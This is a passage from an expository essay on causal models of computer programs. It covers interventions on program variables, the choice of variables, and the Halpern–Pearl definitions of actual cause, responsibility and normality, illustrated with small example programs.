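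Completeness holds only for finite sets of assumptions. Suppose an infinite list of counterfactuals specifies, for each n, that setting Xₙ to 1 would make one other variable, X_f(n), equal to 1 and leave the rest at 0. A program can satisfy any finite part of the list. If no algorithm can compute f, no program can satisfy the whole list, because we could use such a program to compute f(n) by setting Xₙ to 1 and seeing which other variable changed.

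Deciding whether *some* program satisfies a given formula is NP-complete, so it is about as hard as the same problem in ordinary propositional logic. A proposed solution can be checked quickly, but no known method finds solutions quickly in every case. It is enough to search programs of the kind used in the completeness proof, which have branches that show directly what each intervention does and whose length grows at most with the cube of the formula's length.

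An algorithm can always determine whether a set of counterfactuals about programs is consistent, but no algorithm can determine in general whether a particular program satisfies them. Establishing ⟨α⟩β for a deterministic program requires knowing whether it halts under α, which is the halting problem. If the program has a fixed amount of memory, the question is decidable in principle, because a deterministic run must eventually halt or repeat an earlier state.

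Composition holds again for the write-once programs in Ibeling and Icard's 2019 paper. These programs cannot use the test above, which needs to write to a variable more than once, but they could still read a variable before writing to it and detect that an intervention had already set it. The paper separately requires that an intervention change nothing if it sets a variable to the value it would have had anyway, which amounts to requiring composition. Adding composition and a ban on circular influence to the strongest 2018 system gives a complete set of axioms for these programs, and deciding whether a formula is satisfiable remains NP-complete. Ibeling's *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models* (2018) extends the original logic to programs that make random choices.

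### Replacing a rule instead of fixing a value

All of these interventions replace a computation with a constant, but some questions require replacing it with a new rule. In another of Icard's examples, students arrive for an exam, and a student is prepared if she has brought a pencil or if there are enough spare pencils for everyone who needs one. All the students are prepared, and we want to know whether they would still be if there had been five more. The intervention replaces the number of students N with N + 5. There will still be enough spare pencils if the program sets their number equal to the number of students, but there may not be if it draws that number separately.

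In a single run of a deterministic program, any change to the rules that compute its variables can be reproduced by setting those variables to constants. If N is 20, replacing it with N + 5 gives the same run as setting it to 25. For more complicated changes, we can run the program with its new rules, record the values they produce, and set the same variables to those values. The new rules and the constants can give different results if we change the input or also intervene somewhere else. A rule inside a loop may also correspond to an endless list of constants, so writing down the rule is much more practical.

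OmegaC, the language from Tavares and colleagues, allows both kinds of replacement. One of its examples is a firing squad in which the prisoner dies if either of two riflemen shoots. A user can replace "either" with "both" and ask whether the prisoner would have died if it had taken two shots. She can also make one rifleman 20 per cent calmer, in which case his calmness still depends on whatever determined it before.

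Variables in OmegaC can also stand for functions, so an intervention can change a step inside a loop by replacing a function. In a model of a diabetic patient, a loop computes the patient's state at successive times. The state is local to the loop's function, so it can't be referenced from outside. The program therefore passes each state through a function τ that returns it unchanged. The intervention replaces τ with a function that increases food intake at one time and returns every other state unchanged.

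The countdown program could use the same device. Its subtraction line would become `n := τ(n - 1, i)`, where i is the pass number and τ normally returns its first argument. Replacing τ with a function that returns 5 on the first pass and its first argument on later passes makes k end at 6. If the replacement always returns 5, the loop never ends. One-step and held-fixed interventions on n then differ only in which function replaces τ. However, a programmer has to put τ in the right place beforehand.

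Tavares and colleagues also prove that no local rewriting rule can translate OmegaC's intervention operator into the rest of the language. They give two expressions that behave identically in every program without interventions, but in one program with interventions, the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. So replacing an expression with an equivalent one, as compilers routinely do, can change the answer to a counterfactual question.

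Witty, Lew and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian causal inference via probabilistic program synthesis*, treat interventions as functions that edit source code. Their example concerns whether a student's belief in her own ability affects her success at a research project, or whether skill explains both. To model an imaginary pill that fixes her belief, they replace the line for belief with `b = 5`. Encouragement from an adviser adds 3 to her average belief, which still depends on her skill. Taking a test raises her average skill by 2 and makes her belief follow her skill much more closely. In principle, they allow any rule for changing the code, including one that adds new variables. This flexibility suits their aim of modelling experiments, but unrestricted edits would bring back the problem with patches, where almost anything in a program can depend on almost anything else. They leave open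 whether their approach would be useful for counterfactuals.

A counterfactual edit must not change the record of what actually happened. *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (2026) describes an existing method for ProbLog, a probabilistic logic programming language. The method makes two copies of the program, uses one for the observations and applies the edit only to the other. A deterministic program with a known input doesn't need the first copy, because there are no unknown values to infer from the observations.

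Even an edit that only fixes a value can differ from Icard's intervention. The edit in Witty and colleagues replaces every assignment to the chosen variable with a constant. For the countdown program, both methods keep n at 5 and the loop runs forever. In the program for Bea and Cam, the edit would change line 3 to `B := 1` and leave B at its starting value of 0 until then. With A at 1, Cam would see nobody at line 2 and go to help. C would end at 1, as composition requires, whereas Icard's definition gives 0.

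## Which sets of program variables can be intervened on?

So far we have intervened on places where a program stores values. We can also describe a program's state with quantities it never stores. After any pass of the countdown loop, for example, we could note the sum n + k, or only whether n is even. Unlike "what if n had been 5?", the question "what if the sum had been 7?" may have several answers or none.

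An *admissible variable set* is a set of variables on which interventions are well defined and do not contradict one another. Four conditions rule out most inadmissible sets. The variables must be distinct, the program must be able to continue from every combination of their values, setting one variable must leave the other equations unchanged, and hidden state must not carry an influence that bypasses the chosen variables.

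### Distinct variables

Suppose a program stores a = 2 and b = 4, and we choose a, b and their average as our variables. The average is 3. We can't set it to 10 while a and b stay at 2 and 4, because no state of the program has all three values.

In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) bar variables whose values are logically related. Suppose Martha says "hello" loudly, and one variable records whether she says "hello" while another records whether she says it loudly. An intervention could then require her to say it loudly without saying it, which is meaningless. David Lewis had already added a similar rule to his theory of causation, so that Martha's saying "hello" would not count as a cause of her saying it loudly. The rule has a further justification in a structural causal model, which must give a result for each intervention.

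Some variables can't be set independently because they are related by definition. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) considers the hours that a person spends in a day on work, exercise, sleep and everything else. The four numbers must add up to 24, so they can't all be set to 7, and none can be changed alone. The effect of more work on health therefore can't be separated from the effect of less sleep or exercise. The paper distinguishes such constraints from regularities that a mechanism produces, which could change if the mechanism were replaced.

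Programs often turn a definition into a mechanism by storing the result. If a program runs `m := (a + b) / 2`, then m is a memory location with its own contents. An intervention can set m to 10 while a is 2 and b is 4, and later lines that read m will get 10. The average of a and b is still 3, but m no longer holds it. So m is a distinct variable from a and b, unlike their average.

We could instead keep the average and leave out a and b. That removes the contradiction but makes the intervention ambiguous, since many pairs of numbers have an average of 10. Dong discusses a similar medical case in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*. Total cholesterol has two main components, LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. A medium total can come from high LDL with low HDL or from medium amounts of both, and these may affect the heart very differently.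 So a trial that lowered patients' total cholesterol would not reveal a single effect of a medium total.

Dong adds that an intervention can be ambiguous with respect to one effect and not another. In the countdown program, n and k are both 1 after the first pass. We could raise their sum to 7 by setting n to 6, which leads to six more passes, or by setting k to 6, which leads to one more. Either way k ends at 7, because each remaining pass moves 1 from n to k. So as long as n isn't negative, setting the sum to 7 is ambiguous with respect to the number of passes but not the final value of k.

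### Combinations the program can continue from

Even when variables are distinct, the program may be unable to continue from some combinations of their values. If a later line divides a by b and b is set to 0, that line has no result. The modeller can rule out that setting or add a special value for the failure. Peters and Halpern (2021), in *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables*, suggest an "error" value for a similar case, where a physical system's differential equations have no solution after an intervention.

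When some combinations of values are impossible, it can be better to choose other variables. In a standard philosophical example, an engineer throws a switch that sends a train down the left track instead of the right, and the tracks rejoin before the station. Halpern and Pearl once modelled this with one variable for whether the train is on the left track and another for whether it is on the right. Halpern and Hitchcock object that a train can't be on both tracks at once. They recommend using variables for whether each track is blocked, because any combination of those is possible.

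The earlier model of the countdown program has this kind of fault. It lets us set c₂, the test before the second pass, to 0 and n₂ to 5 together, which describes a pass that didn't run but wrote 5 anyway. The equations still give a result, in which the loop ends after one pass and nothing reads n₂. But no run of the program matches it, unless we reinterpret n₂ as a value written to memory from outside the program. The value ⊥, for "not executed", doesn't prevent this, because we can set n₂ to 5 instead.

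Halpern and Hitchcock give an example of what happens without such a value. Suppose one variable records whether Jones is born, and another records whether he dies shortly before his 80th birthday or lives on. If Jones is never born, neither value of the second variable fits. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that a model with this second variable can't show that his birth caused his death.

A single variable can also combine too much. Suppose we replaced p and q in the backup program with one variable for which service takes the payment. It would have two values, because exactly one service takes the payment on any run with a request. We then couldn't ask what would happen if both services failed, or if both charged the customer. This variable breaks Halpern and Hitchcock's rule that the values of one variable should exclude one another, because "the main service takes the money" doesn't exclude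 "the backup takes the money".

### Setting one variable at a time

An intervention on one variable is supposed to leave all the other equations as they were. Geiger and colleagues build this into a general test for operations on causal models. They call a set of operations an *intervention algebra* if it obeys the same algebraic laws as interventions that replace equations with constants. One consequence is that two operations on different variables can happen in either order with the same result. (Order does matter for two settings of the same variable. In Peters and Halpern's definition, the later one overrides the earlier.)

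The average of a and b fails this test even after we remove its ambiguity. Suppose "set the average to 10" means adding the same amount to a and b until their average is 10. Starting from a = 2 and b = 4, we want to combine this with setting a to 0.

| Order | a | b | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a to 0, then the average to 10 | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| Set the average to 10, then a to 0 | 0 | 11 | 5.5 |

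Each operation undoes the other, so applying them in sequence does not give "a = 0 and the average is 10" a fixed meaning. The state a = 0, b = 20 fits the description, but neither order reaches it.

Modularity can also fail among variables that a program does store. Many computers keep instructions in the same memory as data. If a program can overwrite its own instructions, one memory location may contain the rule for computing another variable, so changing its contents changes that variable's equation. We can restore modularity by treating the stored instruction as a variable too. The other variable's equation then becomes "apply the instruction stored at that location", which stays the same when we intervene on the instruction.

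### Influence through hidden state

A model can safely leave out many of a program's variables. If we drop q from the backup program, we can substitute its equation into the last line and write out = p OR (req AND NOT p). With req = 1, setting p to 0 still gives out = 1. We lose only the ability to intervene on q.

Omitting a variable becomes harmful when the way we set a chosen variable also changes the omitted one. Suppose a program stores an account balance in t and a second copy in h, which it uses for display, and both are 3. If we use a debugger to write 8 into t, the program still displays 3. If we call the program's own routine for updating the balance, both copies change and it displays 8. In each case t is 8, so a model that contains only t and the displayed number can't predict the displayed number from t.

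Peters and Halpern describe a game with the same structure. One of two shells hides a dollar. Suzy turns over one shell, and the house then turns over the other. Both shells end up turned over whichever she picks, but she wins the dollar only if she picked the one hiding it, so no equation can give her winnings from the state of the shells. One solution is to add a variable for Suzy's choice, but Peters and Halpern find this redundant because the intervention already describes her choice. They instead use a more general kind of model, which assigns outcomes directly to interventions. For the account program, though, adding a variable seems better because the second copy is a real memory location that we can set separately, so including it adds information.

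The two copies of the balance agree in every ordinary run, so nobody would notice from watching the program that they need to be distinguished. Janzing and Garrido Mejia make the same point about the effect of today's air temperature on tomorrow's. "The temperature" could mean that of a small volume of air around the sensor or the average over the whole region. The two largely agree when we only observe them, but warming the region would affect tomorrow's weather, while warming only the air around the sensor would have almost no effect.

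Hidden state can also enter through a variable whose values are too coarse. If a model of the countdown program replaced n with a flag for whether n is 0, the flag would determine whether the next pass runs but not the final k, since setting the flag to "not 0" could mean that n is 1 or 5. How fine a variable must be depends on what else is in the model. In Halpern and Hitchcock's example, a stuck door opens only if the owner gives it a solid push. A variable with two values, solid push or no solid push, is enough to predict whether the door opens. If the model also includes an alarm that goes off at any push, the variable needs a third value for an ordinary push.

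### Which values may be set?

Suppose a program stores a list in a buffer, which is a row of memory cells, and records the list's length in a field called len. The buffer contains 7, 2 and 4, and len is 3. The program adds up the first len cells and returns 13. If we set len to 5, the program also reads the two cells after the list, which belong to another part of the program and contain 90 and 15, and it returns 118.

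In a language that doesn't check the bounds of a buffer, the machine will carry out this run without reporting an error. But the answer depends on what is stored next to the list. After a small change elsewhere in the program, the neighbouring cells might contain 0 and 6, and the answer would be 19. The algorithm, "add up the numbers in the list", doesn't determine either result.

At the level of the algorithm, the problem is again that the variables aren't distinct. The length of a list is by definition the number of items in it, so a list of three items can't have length 5. In memory, len is a separate cell that can contain any number that fits, so setting it to 5 is well defined for the machine but not for the algorithm. An engineer worried about corrupted memory or an attack may want to know what happens in this run, but someone trying to understand the algorithm will learn little from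 it.

One way to avoid such values is to use only those that the program produces without intervention. Geiger and colleagues describe *interchange interventions*, which fix a variable at the value it would take on another input. They are common in research on neural networks, where they are sometimes called "activation patching". In the backup program with req = 1, setting p to 0 is an interchange intervention, because p is 0 when req is 0. Setting q to 1 isn't, because q is 0 on both inputs.

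*Recursive* interchange interventions can also use values that a variable takes in a run that already contains an interchange intervention. For example, q becomes 1 when req is 1 and we set p to 0, so we can copy that value of q into a run where p is 1 and see what happens when both services charge the customer. Each value occurs in some run, but the program never produces the two together, with or without the first intervention.

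For the same reason, interchange interventions don't necessarily solve the problem with the buffer. If another input gives the program a list of five items, len is 5 on that input. Copying this value into the run with three items is an interchange intervention, and it makes the program read two cells too many. To avoid this, we have to copy the length and the contents together. Restricting each variable to values it takes on some input doesn't guarantee that the values are consistent with each other.

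The restriction can also rule out useful interventions. The countdown program has no input, so n₁ is 1 in its only ordinary run, and an interchange intervention can only set it to 1 again. Applying interchange interventions recursively doesn't help, because the first one changes nothing and so produces no new values. But setting n₁ to 5 distinguished subtracting 1 from halving, so someone who allowed only interchange interventions would have to treat these two programs as alike. They also couldn't ask what happens when a cosmic ray leaves a value in memory that no input produces.

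With free setting, we can ask all these questions, but the answers to some depend on incidental details of the machine. We also don't need to know which values are reachable. No algorithm can determine for every program whether some input will give a variable a particular value, because such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem. When there are only a few inputs and every run halts, we can find the reachable values by running the program on all of them.

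### Two descriptions of the same state

Two sets of variables can both meet all four conditions and still give different answers to the same counterfactual. The program below, which takes x and y as inputs, is an example.

```
u   := x
v   := y
out := u OR v
```

With x = y = 1, all three variables are 1. If we set u to 0, v and out are still 1.

Now we describe the same states with u and w, where w is x XOR y. (XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1.) Since v = u XOR w, each pair of values for u and v corresponds to exactly one pair for u and w. Such a one-to-one re-description is a *translation*. In this model, u and w are computed from the inputs, v is computed from u and w, and out is u OR v as before. Both models give the same values on every ordinary run.

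With x = y = 1, w is 0. Setting u to 0 doesn't affect w, because w's equation uses only the inputs. So v = 0 XOR 0 = 0, and out is 0.

| Run with x = y = 1 | u | v | u XOR v | out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| do(u = 0), leaving v as it was | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| do(u = 0), leaving w as it was | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The claim "if u had been 0, out would have been 0" is false in one description and true in the other, yet both sets of variables meet the conditions. We can set u and v, or u and w, to any of the four combinations of values, and each combination leads to a definite output. Changing one variable leaves the other's equation intact, and neither description hides any of the state. Allowing only interchange interventions doesn't decide between the descriptions, because in both of them each of the four combinations occurs on some input.

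The disagreement arises because the two descriptions hold different variables fixed when u changes. With u and v as the variables, v stays fixed. With u and w, w stays fixed, and because w records whether u and v differ, v must change along with u. Each description can express the other's intervention, but only by setting two variables. The second description's do(u = 0) is do(u = 0, v = 0) in the first, and changing u to 0 without changing v requires do(u = 0, w = 1) in the second.

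### Proposals for choosing the variables

Dong reports that James Woodward and others consider a variable X suitable for studying an effect on Y only if there are well-defined interventions on X with respect to Y. This constraint rules out total cholesterol in the study of heart disease but allows u in both descriptions, since u has a definite effect on out in each. Dong doesn't expect the constraint to settle every case. He regards the choice of variables as highly pragmatic and says a set may suit one study but not another.

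Woodward's definition of an *ideal intervention*, which Dong uses, looks more discriminating. An ideal intervention on X with respect to Y must break X's dependence on its usual causes. It must not affect Y by any route that bypasses X, and it must be independent of anything else that affects Y by such a route. We can apply this definition to two physical actions on the three-line program, one that flips the bit u and one that flips u and v together.

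Which intervention on u is ideal depends on the variables we choose. If our variables are u and v, flipping u alone is an ideal intervention on u. Flipping both isn't, because the change to v affects the output without passing through u. If our variables are u and w, flipping both u and v is the ideal intervention on u, because it leaves w unchanged and the change in v counts as an effect of u. Flipping only u isn't ideal in this case, because it also changes w, which affects the output by a route that bypasses u.

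This is an example of the circularity that Janzing and Garrido Mejia want to avoid. They imagine a sealed box with several voltage meters and a knob for each. To tell whether a knob acts on only one voltage, we have to know which of the other changes are effects of that voltage, which is part of the causal structure we were turning the knobs to learn. Opening the box and tracing the wires might help. But in a second box, the knobs move a linkage of arms and hinges with four degrees of freedom, and we can describe its position with various combinations of angles and distances. Which of these quantities a knob acts on depends on the description we choose, even when we can see the whole mechanism.

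Some philosophers think that a causal claim should always mention its variables. In *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022), Parkkinen says that Woodward first defined causation relative to a chosen set of variables and later dropped this relativity from his most general notion of a cause. Parkkinen argues that Woodward should have kept it. On that view, the two answers about u don't conflict, because they answer different questions. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’* (2016), however, Franklin-Hall argues that Woodward's account lacks effective constraints on the choice of variables and therefore fails to explain why high-level explanations are sometimes better than detailed ones.

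Halpern and Hitchcock don't expect to find a uniquely correct set of variables. They consider the choice partly subjective, but once someone has made it, the world determines which equations are right. *Causes and Explanations*, the paper that sets out the Halpern–Pearl definition of actual causation, also makes the choice depend partly on what the model is for. An earlier version of the paper acknowledges that there is no general theory of how to choose. The choice matters to that definition because it can change which events count as causes.

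Halpern and Hitchcock say a choice of variables can be criticised by showing that it leads to wrong or misleading predictions about interventions. Their example is a careless camper who will go camping in June unless there is a forest fire in May, and who will start a fire if he goes. If one variable records whether the fire happens in May, in June or not at all, the equations imply that causing a fire in June would make him go camping at the start of June. Using a separate variable for each month avoids this mistake, as does giving each write in a program its own variable. But we can't use this kind of criticism to choose between v and w, because each description correctly predicts the results of its own interventions.

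Peters and Halpern make a list of allowed interventions part of the model. They describe these interventions as "feasible or meaningful". For a program, the list could exclude setting len to more than the number of items, or giving n₂ a value when the second pass doesn't run. The list can also include two interventions without including their combination. In the shell game, for example, Suzy may turn over either shell but not both. The list is a good place to record such decisions, but someone still has to make them. They also have to choose the variables first, since each entry in the list sets some of them to values.

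Janzing and Garrido Mejia begin with actions rather than variables. They declare some actions on the system *elementary*, then look for variables and arrows such that each elementary action changes the mechanism of only one variable. This distinguishes the two descriptions of the three-line program. If the elementary actions are flipping u alone and flipping v alone, then u and v are suitable variables, but u and w aren't, because flipping u alone would change the mechanisms of both. If the elementary actions are flipping u and v together and flipping v alone, then u and w are suitable, because the first action changes only the mechanism of u and the second changes only that of w.

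In Janzing and Garrido Mejia's definition, each variable must have at least one elementary action. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) objects that this may be too restrictive, since it can disqualify a graph merely because no available action changes one of its mechanisms. For example, a program might read a constant from a chip that nobody can rewrite, and it would be odd if this kept the constant out of a causal model of the program. A larger difficulty for our purposes is that the definition replaces the choice of variables with a choice of elementary actions, so someone who prefers w can declare that flipping both bits is elementary.

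### What the program's instructions decide

Choosing variables is easier for programs than for most of the systems in this literature. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) points out that a causal story doesn't make explicit which variables a model should use. A program's text does, because it names the places where values are stored, and each assignment writes to one of them. If we treat a single write as the elementary action, the variables we can intervene on in the three-line program are u and v. The program never computes or stores w, and changing u while preserving u XOR v takes two writes.

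A different program could give us u and w.

```
u   := x
w   := x XOR y
v   := u XOR w
out := u OR v
```

For every input, this program gives the same values of u, v and out as the original. But when x and y are 1 and we set u to 0, it returns 0 and the original returns 1. Each description of the state now has its own program, and the text of that program determines what setting u does.

I think a completely general rule would be out of place here, because only relative to a language do a program's instructions determine which sets of variables can be intervened on. A compiler might pack the variables u and v into one memory word to save space, so that the smallest write the processor can make changes both. It might also keep u in a register and never store it in memory. The source text still gives a definite answer about u, but a person with access only to the hardware would have to work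 out which physical changes correspond to changing u.

The variables in the instructions also don't always suit the question we're asking. We can set len to 5, which is useful for studying memory errors but not for studying the algorithm. If the program doesn't compute the average of a and b, we have to specify how a and b would change in order to ask about changing the average. In both cases, we can work out from the program text exactly what each change would do, but which change to make depends on what we want to know.

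Geiger and colleagues hold that anyone who gives a computational explanation must commit, at least implicitly, to a causal interpretation of the computational model. Someone who knows which program a machine is running can get that interpretation from the program's text. If the dispute is about which program a physical device is running, we can't use the text to choose the device's variables, because we don't yet know which text applies.

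## When is one step of a run an actual cause of its result?

For a known program with a settled list of variables, we can ask whether one step of a run caused its result. The obvious test is whether the result would have been different without the step, which lawyers call the "but-for" test. In the countdown program, k ended at 2, but it would have ended at 6 if n₁ had been 5 instead of 1. By this test, n₁ = 1 is a cause of the final k.

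The test gives the wrong answer for the backup program. With `req = 1`, setting `p` to 0 triggers the backup, and `out` is still 1, so `p = 1` fails the test. Yet in the original run, the main service made the payment and the backup did nothing. Philosophers call this *preemption* because one process produces the result and thereby stops another from producing it.

The Halpern–Pearl definition of an actual cause keeps the but-for test but lets us hold other variables at chosen values, called the *contingency*, while we apply it. Holding q at 0, for example, stops the backup from hiding the effect of p. Without limits on the contingency, too many things would count as causes. Halpern and Pearl set limits in 2001 and tightened them in 2005, and Halpern replaced them with a simpler rule in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015).

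### Three versions of the definition

The candidate cause is a set X of inner variables with their actual values x. The result φ can be any statement about the values of inner variables, such as out = 1. Outside inputs like req keep their actual values throughout and can't be causes. X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions.

- **AC1.** In the actual run, X = x and φ is true.
- **AC2.** The result depends on X under a permitted contingency (see below).
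- **AC3.** X is minimal, so no smaller set of variables taken from X meets AC1 and AC2.

AC3 excludes irrelevant parts from a cause. Halpern notes that without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also be a cause. The three versions of the definition differ in AC2.

- **Original (2001).** We can divide the inner variables into two groups, Z and W, with X inside Z, and find values x′ for X and w for W such that (a) φ is false under do(X = x′, W = w), and (b) φ is true under do(X = x, W = w, Z′ = z) for every subset Z′ of Z, where z stands for the actual values.
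- **Updated (2005).** Part (a) is the same. In part (b), φ must be true under do(X = x, W′ = w, Z′ = z) for every subset W′ of W as well as every subset Z′ of Z.
- **Modified (2015).** There is a set W of inner variables, with actual values w, and there are values x′ for X such that φ is false under do(X = x′, W = w).

The original version lets us set the variables in W to values they never had in the run. Part (a) is the but-for test under that contingency. Part (b) requires X = x to be enough to produce the result under the same contingency, even if we also return some variables in Z to their actual values. In the updated version, X = x must still be enough when we set only some of the variables in W to their contingency values. The modified version lets us freeze variables only at their actual values. It doesn't need part (b), because setting X and W to their actual values changes nothing,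 so φ stays true.

An example from Mark Hopkins and Pearl prompted the 2005 change. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. As a line of code, this is `death := (load AND shoot) OR c`. In the actual run, A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C does, so load = 1, shoot = 0 and c = 1. Loading a gun that nobody fired did not kill the prisoner. But the original version lets us set shoot to 1 and c to 0, and death then depends on load, so load = 1 counts as a cause. The updated version rules this out because if we set c to 0 and leave shoot at 0, the prisoner survives even though load is 1, which violates part (b). The modified version doesn't let us set c to 0 at all.

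The updated version still counts some odd things as causes. Halpern discusses Brad Weslake's example of a lamp that is on if at least two of three switches are in the same position. Each switch can be at −1, 0 or 1. The first is at 1 and the other two are at −1, so the first seems to have nothing to do with the lamp being on. But if the second switch had been at 1, moving the first to 0 would have left all three in different positions and turned the lamp off. The updated version therefore counts the first switch's position as a cause. The modified version doesn't, because the second switch was actually at −1.

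The modified version is the strictest of the three. Halpern proves that any variable that belongs to a cause under the modified version is a cause by itself under the other two. Under all three, a single variable that passes the but-for test is a cause. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and he thinks the best one can do is show that a definition is useful.

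### The backup program

We apply the modified version to the backup program by holding q at its actual value of 0 and setting p to 0. Then out is 0 OR 0, which is 0. AC1 holds because p and out were both 1, and AC3 holds because p is a single variable. So p = 1 is an actual cause of out = 1. The original and updated versions give the same result, since they also allow us to hold q at 0.

The idle backup is not a cause under any version. For q = 0 to be a cause, we would have to set q to 1 and find a contingency in which out becomes 0. But out is p OR q, so it is 1 whenever q is 1.

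### When both services always charge

Now suppose the second service no longer waits for the first to fail.

```
p   := req
q   := req
out := p OR q
```

The run with req = 1 is a case of *overdetermination*, because both services charge the customer and either charge alone would have paid the bill.

| Intervention, with req = 1 | p | q | out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| do(p = 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
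| do(q = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| do(p = 0, q = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the modified version, p = 1 alone is not a cause. If we set p to 0, q is 1 whether we hold it there or let its equation set it, so out is still 1. The same is true of q = 1. Setting both to 0 makes out 0, so p = 1 and q = 1 together are a cause, and each alone is only part of a cause.

The earlier versions count p = 1 and q = 1 as two separate causes. They let us set q to 0 as a contingency, although q was actually 1, and out then depends on p.

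It isn't obvious which answer is better. Under the earlier versions, each charge is a cause of the bill being paid, and in ordinary speech we would probably say the same. But Halpern points out that under those versions each event is also a cause when the result needs both. If the last line were `out := p AND q`, p = 1 and q = 1 would each pass the but-for test and be a cause under every version. Only the modified version distinguishes this program from the one with OR. Halpern also suggests that what we call causes in everyday language often correspond to parts of causes in his definition. If so, much of the disagreement is about whether to use the word "cause" for the whole or for its parts.

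### Degree of responsibility

A yes-or-no definition of cause treats a vote won by 11 to 0 like one won by 6 to 5, although each winning vote seems to matter more in the second. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) therefore defines a *degree of responsibility*. The degree is 0 for anything that isn't a cause and 1/(k + 1) for a cause, where k is the smallest number of other variables whose values we have to change before the result depends on it. Each winning voter has degree 1 in the 6 to 5 vote, where no other vote has to change, and degree 1/6 in the 11 to 0 vote, where five others have to switch sides first.

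In the program where both services charge, the result depends on p once we change q from 1 to 0. This is one change, so p = 1 has degree 1/2, as does q = 1.

Chockler and Halpern used the original definition of a cause. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) gives a formula that fits the modified definition. A variable's degree of responsibility is still 1/k, but k is now calculated by adding the number of variables in a cause that includes it to the number of variables we hold fixed. We use the smallest possible total. When both services charge, the cause has two variables and we hold nothing fixed, so each variable again has degree 1/2.

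The formulas give p = 1 different degrees in the backup program, where we hold q at its actual value, 0. Chockler and Halpern count only changed values, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. The later formula counts the one variable in the cause and the one held fixed, which makes 2, so the degree is 1/2.

Chockler and Halpern suggest that the measure could help engineers assess fault tolerance, since no component of a robust system should have a high degree. The later formula seems better suited to this, because the earlier one gives p the same degree it would have with no backup, even though the backup program survives the loss of p.

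To use either formula, we must know the program and its input. If we don't, we can average the degree over the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. Chockler and Halpern call this average the *degree of blame*. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one has live bullets. He has responsibility 1 and the rest have 0. Before anyone knows whose bullets are live, each marksman has blame 1/10.

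### How the variables change the verdict

In the backup program, `p = 1` is a cause only if `q` is a variable. If we substitute `q`'s equation into the last line, as in the previous section, we can no longer hold `q` at 0, and setting `p` to 0 leaves `out` at 1. So `p = 1` is no longer a cause under any version of the definition, even though the program's output is the same as before.

Philosophers usually discuss this problem with an example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it otherwise. If the only variables are the two throws and the bottle, the model has the same form as the program where both services charge. The bottle shatters if either child throws, so Suzy and Billy are interchangeable. Halpern and Pearl add a variable for each rock, representing whether it hits the bottle, and let Billy's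 rock hit only if Suzy's doesn't. If we hold "Billy's rock hits" at 0, the bottle survives when Suzy doesn't throw. In this model, her throw is a cause and Billy's isn't.

We can do the same to the program where both services charge by adding one line.

```
p    := req
q    := req
rest := q AND NOT p
out  := p OR rest
```

Out is the same as before for every setting of p and q. When req = 1, rest is 0, and if we hold rest at 0 and set p to 0, out becomes 0. So under the modified version, p = 1 is now a cause by itself, and q = 1 is not part of any cause. Halpern gives a model of this form for a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match could have started, and the extra variable makes the lightning the only cause.

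Many programming languages evaluate `p OR q` by reading p first and reading q only if p is 0. Whether p = 1 is a cause or only part of one can therefore depend on how the language evaluates `OR`.

In the earlier versions, whether something counts as a cause also depends on which values the variables can take. In another of Halpern's examples, two companies dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river, and 80 kilograms is enough to kill the fish. Under these versions, the smaller polluter is a cause if the larger one could have dumped, say, 50 kilograms, but not if it could have dumped only 0 or 100. The modified version keeps the larger amount at 100, so the smaller polluter is not a cause in either case.

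Halpern considers this dependence on the choice of variables a feature. He argues that if a model includes variables for how the fire came about, we probably care about the mechanism and not only about whether there was a fire. Without lightning the forest would still have burned, but through a different mechanism. One might still see the dependence as a defect, because if two companies ran the payment services and disputed who caused a wrong charge, each could look for the variables that suited it.

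His reply is easier to accept given that the two models agree on every counterfactual they share. For the backup program, both give out = 1 under do(p = 0). They differ only in that the larger model, which includes q, can also express do(p = 0, q = 0). In the companies' dispute, someone would still have to choose the variables before anyone could work out the verdicts. The source code is a reasonable place to get them, but a compiler could fold q into the last line, and p = 1 would then be a cause in a model built from the source code but not in one built from the machine code.

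### Normality

Fixing the variables doesn't remove every difficulty. With req = 1, the backup program reduces to the equations p = 1, q = NOT p, and out = p OR q. Two other stories that Halpern discusses have the same equations.

| Story | p = 1 | q = 0 | out = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | The main service takes the money | The backup does nothing | The bill is paid |
| Railway | An engineer sends a train down the right-hand track | The train doesn't take the left-hand track | The train arrives, as the tracks rejoin |
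| Coffee | A bodyguard adds an antidote | An assassin adds poison | The victim survives |

In the coffee story, the assassin adds poison only if the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. Without the antidote, the assassin would not have added poison, and the victim would have survived anyway.

In all three stories, holding q at 0 and setting p to 0 makes out 0, so p = 1 is a cause. This seems right for the payment but wrong for the coffee, where the antidote only counteracted a danger that it had brought about, and for the train, which would have arrived by either track. The equations and the actual values are the same in all three stories, so no definition that uses only those can separate them. Halpern (2008) concluded in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* that there must be more to causation than structural equations.

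Halpern and Hitchcock add a ranking of how normal different situations are, and they count a contingency only if the situation it leads to is at least as normal as what actually happened. This removes both unwanted causes, because each relies on a situation less normal than the actual run. In one, the train stays off the left-hand track when the switch points left. In the other, the assassin poisons coffee that has no antidote in it, which contradicts the story.

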